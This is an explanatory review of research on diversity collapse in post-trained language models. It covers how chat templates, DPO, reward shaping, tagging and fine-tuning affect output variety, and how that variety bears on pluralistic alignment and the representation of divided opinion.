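Chat software wraps every request in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) removed the template and gave five post-trained models only the request. Variety rose in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, the average distance between its answers doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38.

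Smaller changes to the format helped less. Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still produced much less varied answers than the bare request did. Telling the model to be creative while keeping the template added little variety to stories. On one set of prompts, it raised the average distance from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template.

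Fortier and colleagues found the reverse effect in base models, whose metaphors became more alike when the prompt began with an assistant's cheerful opening. Both results suggest that part of the collapse depends on cues that an assistant is speaking.

Removing the template also makes a model less useful for some tasks. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template and tested it with and without one. Without the template, its accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on school mathematics and from 31% to 16% on following precise instructions, but its programming success rose from 16% to 30%. Without the template's markers, a model may continue a request instead of answering it, so some of the recovered variety is probably irrelevant text.

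They also trained a copy of the model on the same examples without a template. It was as good at mathematics and following instructions as the model trained and tested with a template. But the average distance between its short stories was 0.40, closer to the 0.36 with the template than to the 0.47 after removing it. The examples themselves therefore seem to have narrowed the stories.

### Can prompts undo what training did?

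Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining the model. They based this on a single change to how OLMo 3 Think generates its answers, skipping the reasoning before each one, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the gains from verbalized sampling. They didn't ask for several answers at once or remove the chat template.

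The studies also use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues measured the gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times by comparing two prompts on the same post-trained model, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model. In their story test, Think kept about 37% of the base model's variety. If verbalized sampling raised that by 1.6 to 2.1 times, it would reach 59% to 78% of the base level. That would be a large gain for users, but part of the loss would remain. The calculation is only illustrative, since the two teams used different embedding models and Zhang and colleagues didn't test Think.

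*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested post-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by asking for several stories in one conversation and telling the models to vary them. This increased variety, but the stories were still less varied than those from the base models.

Rewording the prompt between requests also helps. When Jang and colleagues did this with open-ended survey questions, the entropy of four models' answers rose by an average of 0.98 nats, equivalent to multiplying the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

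The weights can still be affected despite these gains, because a model produces a different set of probabilities for every prompt. Training can make the answers to one prompt nearly identical and leave more variety in the answers to another. Jang and colleagues tested the role of the weights by adding different amounts of OLMo 2's fine-tuning changes to its base model. Even for the base model alone, 24% of choices would have had to be different to match the requested proportions. The figure rose to 32% with all of the fine-tuning changes, and to 41% with the changes exaggerated by a quarter.

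### Rewarding less common good answers

DPO usually trains a model to favour the highest-scoring answer in a group over the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's formula but changed how they chose the pairs:

1. The model gives many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers with scores near the top form one group, and those with scores near the bottom form another. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the margin is 30%, the groups contain answers scoring at least 7 and at most 3.
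3. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the top group.
4. The rejected answer is the most common one in the bottom group.

A wider margin gives more weight to variety and less to quality. Lanchantin and colleagues judged how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, by how often its words appeared in other answers, or by asking another model.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for 10,000 imaginary people, each with a first name, birthplace and occupation. After ordinary DPO with freshly generated pairs, an average of 8.5% of the valid entries for each attribute were distinct. With the new method, the average was 54.1%. The paper calls this "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the share of distinct entries was more than six times as high. The average reward stayed about the same.

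The original Llama's score of 24.1% makes ordinary DPO look more harmful than it was, because fewer than half of the original model's replies were in the required format and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Converting the percentages into counts gives about 1,100 different entries for each attribute from the original model, 850 after ordinary DPO and 5,400 after the new method.

In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. At a margin of 30%, the method produced 74.6% more variety than ordinary DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, compared with 58 from the new model.

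The gain was smaller in full stories. When Lanchantin and colleagues used the lists as prompts, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's lists, and their reward was about 2% lower. The original Llama wrote all of these stories, so the test shows that varied prompts make stories more varied, but it doesn't show whether the trained model writes more varied stories itself.

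These results show that the loss of variety under DPO depends heavily on which answers developers put in each pair. They don't show whether the new training recovered answers from the base model or taught unusual ones, because Lanchantin and colleagues started from a post-trained model and didn't compare its answers with the base model's.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the pairs. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), counters the tendency of equally good answers to keep the uneven probabilities of the reference model. It picks one good answer that the reference model already favours, called the anchor, and raises the rewards of less common good answers until all of them would be equally likely at the optimum. The extra reward for an answer with the same original score as the anchor is

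β × log(π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(answer))

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Earlier, a reference model solved a problem by one method 45% of the time and by another 5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the extra reward for the rarer method is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. If both methods originally earned 1, the rarer one now earns 1.22, and the optimum uses each half of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It also worked with rewards that ordinary training handles badly, which supports their view that the objective itself contributes to the collapse.

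However, MARA equalises the probabilities of whole texts, not ideas. If a thousand good answers contain the metaphor of time as a river and ten contain the metaphor of time as a weaver, giving all 1,010 the same probability still produces the river metaphor 99% of the time. MARA also depends on the reward model to identify good answers. If the reward model scores a strange answer too highly, MARA will make that answer more common as well.

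### Preserving the base model's choice of subject

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates what a model writes about from how it writes. The researchers, mostly from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, had another model label passages in the base model's training text with short tags for topic, location, characters and other features. They then trained a new model to write these tags before each passage.

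Each fine-tuning example contained a prompt, tags and an answer, but the model learned only from the answer. It therefore continued to choose tags much as it had as a base model. When given a request, it wrote tags and then an answer to match, and the user saw only the answer.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning by having models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled features of the stories, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the table shows the average entropy of those labels.

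| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

When the largest tagged model wrote stories without producing tags first, its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning. The same weights could therefore produce varied or repetitive stories, depending on whether the model generated a subject before the story.

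Accuracy hardly changed. The largest tagged model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The stories were also more varied at the same level of judged quality, though some read oddly. One printed example begins with a soaring crime rate and an "alarming decline in the medical field".

The method's main drawback is that developers have to tag the base model's training text. Adding tags only during fine-tuning produced about as much variety as ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore can't restore variety to an existing chatbot. The researchers tested it only on models much smaller than commercial ones.

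Another experiment in the same paper tested whether narrow data causes narrow outputs. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics. The number of topics affected the tagged models much less. The sets were the same size and differed mainly in breadth, so this is stronger evidence than a search for common words in a corpus that narrow fine-tuning data can narrow outputs, though it doesn't show how narrow commercial data is.

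### Teaching a model to choose among answers

PRISM combines training on several answers to each prompt with random changes to the model's input. Xu and colleagues began with a pool of answers, which for creative writing came from eight teacher models. They grouped the stories by meaning and repeatedly picked the one that covered the most new groups.

They then trained the model with small random changes to the numbers that represent the special marker tokens in its input. The changes differ each time, so the model can learn to associate different changes with different answers. When the trained model writes, new random changes steer it towards different stories.

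The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on story prompts. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and language models judged the quality.

| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Original model with verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Selected stories, no random changes | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM without random changes when writing | 37.7 | 45.4 |
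| Full PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Across the two models and two writing tasks, training on the selected stories alone achieved 83–89% of PRISM's gain in variety over ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the breadth of the training answers matters a great deal. But random changes with unselected stories also produced a large gain, so the contributions of the selection and the random changes overlap.

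Verbalized sampling made the original model slightly more varied than full PRISM did. Much of this variety was therefore available before any training. PRISM's main advantage was better writing. It had the highest quality score in all four comparisons, although some of that improvement was probably due to learning from the teachers' stories.

PRISM also helped with some mathematics problems. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B with PRISM solved seven of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition (23%) within 64 attempts, compared with three (10%) with ordinary fine-tuning.

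The method needs several good answers to every training prompt, and the size of the random changes has to suit the task. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could reach the best possible training score while ignoring these changes. In experiments the model did use them to select answers, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When models are more varied than people

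A remedy can also add too much variety, or be applied to a model that already has enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, uses a collision ratio to compare how varied models and people are. For surveys, this is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is more repetitive than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, which the study calls over-dispersion.

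Four small Gemma and Qwen models answered questions from three large surveys, each time as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models were clearly too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, was closest to the human level.

They then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With fewer examples, fine-tuning sometimes made the problem worse, and on one survey Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it fell toward 1. The outcome of supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on how much data is used as well as whose answers it contains.

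In programming, the two Qwen models were more varied than people before fine-tuning, and the two Gemma models were less varied. The researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions to the same problems. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means more variety than the human solutions. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1, making the Qwen models less varied and the Gemma models more varied.

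Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes. The human programs had all passed the problems' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. As in the comparisons of base models and chatbots, a fairer test would include only correct answers.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model gives the same answers as people. If 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, a model that answers yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time has a ratio of exactly 1. Its answers are as varied as theirs, but its majority answer is no instead of yes.

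## Why is diversity collapse a problem for pluralistic alignment?

Diversity collapse matters more for opinions than for jokes, because a model that repeats one opinion on a divisive question affects whose views its users hear. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI systems that can serve people with differing values and views. Jiang and colleagues describe diversity collapse as a significant challenge to this aim. How serious the challenge is depends on what it means to serve people who disagree.

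### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. To see how they differ, suppose 55% of a country's people think voting should be compulsory, 45% think it should be voluntary, and users ask a chatbot which is better.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers, usually in one reply. The chatbot would set out the case for compulsory voting and the case against it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
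- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking up a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asked for a libertarian's answer, the chatbot would oppose compulsory voting for a libertarian's reasons.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Over many conversations, the chatbot would favour compulsory voting 55% of the time and voluntary voting 45% of the time.

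Diversity collapse directly conflicts only with distributional pluralism, since a model that always gives the same answer can't match the range of views in a divided population. A model that gave every user the same balanced survey of views would still be Overton pluralistic. One that favoured compulsory voting by default would still be steerable if it could argue the other side on request.

Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend every form of pluralism for every use. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a company wouldn't want its customer-service chatbot to pick a policy at random. Distributional pluralism also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it requires someone to choose which population the model should match, which has no obvious answer for a chatbot with users all over the world.

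They expected post-training to reduce distributional pluralism because, unlike training on prediction, it doesn't reward a model for matching the proportions in its data. To test this, they compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of answers, which is zero when the proportions are identical and grows as they diverge.

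| Model | US: base | US: post-trained | Japan: base | Japan: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Post-training moved every model further from both populations. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where it moved closer, but Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the post-trained OpenAI model was built from the base model they compared it with. A model's distance could increase because its answers became more concentrated or because they shifted toward different options. The entropy of the answers also fell, so concentration explains at least part of the increase.

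### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Preference training can produce this concentration even when the raters represent the population perfectly. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

If 55% of raters prefer the answer in favour of compulsory voting, the two answers' rewards differ by log(55/45), or about 0.2. The optimum derived earlier multiplies the starting odds of the majority's answer by exp(0.2/β), or equivalently (55/45)^(1/β). With β at 0.05, the exponent on 55/45 is 20. If both answers start equally likely, the majority's answer ends up with a probability of about 98%.

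The table gives the majority answer's probability at the optimum for other majorities and penalty strengths, again with equal starting probabilities.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards the minority's preferences. They stress that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it.

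Even with β at 1, the trained model's answers match the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers support voluntary voting. After training at β = 1, only 23% of the model's answers would support compulsory voting, although 55% of raters preferred that answer.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this sort of imbalance in real models by sampling pairs of answers to the same prompt. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. They suspect that length partly explains this, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. A long and a short essay in favour of compulsory voting would show the same imbalance, so we can't tell from these pairs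 how far the models favoured one view over another.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for giving improbable answers. At the optimum, each answer's probability is then proportional to exp(R(y)), and a 55–45 split among raters stays 55–45 in the model. In practice, this sometimes produced gibberish, including a reply that repeated "thank" over and over. Almost all possible sequences of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model can't be trusted to score them all correctly.

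A revised version gives the bonus only to text that the reference model finds reasonably probable. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences between pairs of answers by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But it did not make the outputs more varied, and their entropy was lower than with ordinary RLHF in every setting tested.

The 98% figure, like the earlier calculations of the optimum, shows which way training pushes a model but not how far a real model will go. Raters also judge answers rather than opinions, so a supporter of voluntary voting might prefer a well-written case for the other side, and many raters might prefer an answer that covers both.

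### When raters form separate groups

A 55–45 split could come from a population in which everyone is nearly undecided, or from two camps with firm, opposing views. A reward model trained only on the pooled comparisons can't distinguish these cases. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the consequences for the smaller camp.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the answer in favour of compulsory voting nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer it one time in ten. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A single reward model learns this figure, which describes neither group, and training then pushes the language model further towards the larger group's answer.

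Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it applies when the model has no information about which group it is serving. If the prompt stated the user's view, a single reward model could in principle score the same answer differently for each group.

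In one experiment, they trained reward models on the choices of two groups of users with different preferences, simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted a group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

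When majority users outnumbered minority users 10:1, the reward model was right less than half the time for the minority, which is worse than random guessing. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the users.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group. Their program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. It then trains the language model, at each step, to serve whichever group is currently worst off. Against the original model, the resulting model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward, with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority data, won 55% and 45%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which used only 50 prompts.

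In a smaller test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies both. But a one-line answer on compulsory voting can't satisfy both supporters and opponents, so helping the worse-off group would mean alternating between each side's answer or writing a longer one that covers both.

### Scoring answers that divide people

Preference datasets usually contain too few ratings per answer to show how much people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* addresses this with 31,250 human judgments on 50 open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Of these judgments, 18,750 are ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, and 12,500 are choices between two answers. The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options.

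Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on the probability each model assigned to the answer), six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The scores matched human opinion less closely when answers were about equally good or when the raters disagreed strongly.

Part of the drop in correlation for equally good answers is a statistical effect. When only answers with similar average ratings remain, the differences between them are small and partly due to chance, so even an excellent judge's scores would correlate less well with the ratings. The sets of disputed answers were also small. The smallest contained the most disputed 2% of 750 answers, or about 15. The problem for training is still real, because a small error in the scores can make one of several equally liked answers dominate.

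### One answer that covers several views

Users may still get as much information from a model whose answers became less diverse after alignment. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that aligned models tend to combine in one long answer the information that a base model spreads over many short ones. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from sources such as Reddit, sampling each model five times per question.

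GPT-4 sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", and few covered both sides. The chat model's answers were much more often "both", and its position varied much less between samples. Its answers were also about 11 times as long as the base model's.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. Content missing from the chat model's answer mostly came from unhelpful base-model answers. This suggests that much of the lost variety was irrelevant text, and that the chat model had combined much of the rest into a single reply.

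The best argument for not worrying about collapse on contested questions is that a single answer can present several views. A user who asks about compulsory voting once will probably learn more from a survey of both sides than from an answer that gives one side at random. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the view that Overton pluralism is compatible with current alignment methods, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

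The comparison has weaknesses, though. The base model was small and old, and its answers to the controversial questions averaged only 2.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, so it had little good material to lose. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, and it may have given higher scores to answers that sounded like a chatbot's. Presenting both sides is also not always right. One of the controversial questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where a balanced survey of views would mislead readers. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this false balance. They also warn that raters like assertive answers, which could push training away from such surveys altogether.

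An answer that surveys several views can still be too narrow, because the definition requires all the reasonable ones. If a chatbot always gives the same three arguments about compulsory voting, no user will see a fourth, even by asking again. OLMo 3's answers to contested questions became much more alike after post-training. A model also can't survey views when it has to vote in a simulated election or fill in one box on a form, because it must pick a side.

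Some researchers train models directly for this form of pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to merge answers from several others trained to represent different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover several perspectives in one reply.

### Taking the other side on request

Another defence of uniform answers is that users can override a default. A chatbot may suggest a meat dish to a stranger if it suggests something else to a user who says she is vegan. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback. They distinguish two changes that could occur separately: "default collapse", where a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, and "steerability loss", where the model becomes worse at taking up another perspective when told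 to.

In their experiments, however, the two appeared together. They trained models towards one side of cultural differences such as individualism and collectivism. At each stage of training, they also prompted the models to answer according to a description of one of the two sides. The models could follow either side well at first, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side whichever one the prompt asked for. In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker KL penalty made this worse.

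Some partly trained models that no longer picked the opposing side's answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words. Further training weakened that ability too.

A model could fail to follow such an instruction because it refuses or because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues showed the models two answers and asked which one expressed a given perspective. The models' ability to recognise a perspective often declined at almost the same rate as steerability, and refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

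They then took fully trained copies of Llama 3.1, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them on correctly answered recognition questions for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. The quick recovery still suggests that the models had kept some trace of the opposing view. It also shows that developers can repair steerability without making the default more varied, which supports the defence of uniform defaults.

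The training data was deliberately one-sided, whereas companies train their models on many goals and values at once, including following users' instructions. Commercial training may therefore reduce steerability less.

In an example from Rios-Sialer, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a love story about a nurse and by default wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story already began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman. This is one prompt and one older model, and a pronoun is a much weaker cue than an explicit instruction, but users often reveal what they want through such cues.

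A model that changes its answer when asked to take a perspective isn't necessarily steerable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the new answer may not represent that perspective faithfully. A chatbot asked to speak for opponents of compulsory voting could produce a caricature they would reject. Sorensen and colleagues see the same risk when developers define a group too broadly and flatten the differences within it.

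### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during training. The developer specifies a target, q, which states how often each perspective should appear in the model's answers. Training then maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, minus a further penalty for straying from the target. If w is the weight of that further penalty, the share of answers that express a perspective s at the optimum is

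share(s) ∝ RLHF share(s)^(1 − a) × q(s)^a, where a = w / (β + w)

The "RLHF share" is the share ordinary training would have produced. In the voting example, that was 98% for compulsory voting, with β at 0.05. If the target is 55% and w is also 0.05, a is one half and the share for compulsory voting falls to about 89%. Raising w to 0.45 lowers it to 64%.

The new penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. The chatbot might therefore argue for voluntary voting in 36% of its answers but use the same essay each time.

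The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and another to place each answer on a scale between its two sides. It pools these ratings over all the relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled mix is also the more natural target, since users need to encounter different perspectives across many questions, not in repetitions of one. But a model could still meet this target if it always favoured the individualist side of one question and the collectivist side of another. In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 model, the method moved answers closer to the target on one cultural difference, while reward training made them one-sided on another. It is not yet known whether the method preserves steerability.

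Developers can also train on real survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer to political questions. On questions held out of training, the average distance between the model's proportions and people's was 0.13. The original model's distance was 0.22 across the whole dataset, and choosing the single best temperature reduced it only to 0.17. In a separate experiment, training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others. Some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions.

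The improvement was limited to multiple-choice answers. When Jo asked open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, the fine-tuned model's replies did not differ noticeably from the original's. Training the model to match the proportions of A, B and C evidently didn't widen the range of opinion it expressed in prose. The fine-tuned model also did worse than the original on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

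Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it lost some of its ability to write. It stopped partway through about a third of its short stories and left the punchlines off its jokes. The jokes' set-ups were more varied than those of the original model, which mainly told one type of joke. However, one of the printed set-ups was about why the scarecrow won an award, the joke ChatGPT told most often in early 2023.

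Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates a country's opinions by constructing plausible demographic groups from public statistics. It has the model generate several perspectives for each group, predicts how people with each perspective would answer and combines the predictions. This needs no survey answers for training, but it uses the model to forecast opinion rather than making the model's own answers more varied.

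Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured that difference in *Speak vs. Know* (this Liu is not the author of *The Alignment Tax*). They asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the percentages each model wrote down with the probabilities it gave to the answer options when it had to choose one. As in the survey test by Jang and colleagues, the written percentages were much closer to the real results than the probabilities were. On 37% of questions, the most likely answer differed between the two methods.

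A model can therefore score well on distributional pluralism by describing a range of opinion that its own answers never show. It can also score well by coincidence. One model's written percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in almost any other country, apparently because both were spread nearly evenly over the options.

Liu and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the two sets of figures, with weights chosen so that the most likely answer is usually the one the model would give. Suppose a model writes that 55% of people favour compulsory voting, but gives that answer a probability of only 5% when it has to choose. An average with 80% of the weight on the written figure gives 45%, which keeps the spread of opinion and correctly shows that the model would choose voluntary voting. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement with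 the models' own top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%, but moved the figures slightly further from the human results. The average describes the model better but doesn't change its behaviour, so the model in this example would still choose voluntary voting 95% of the time.
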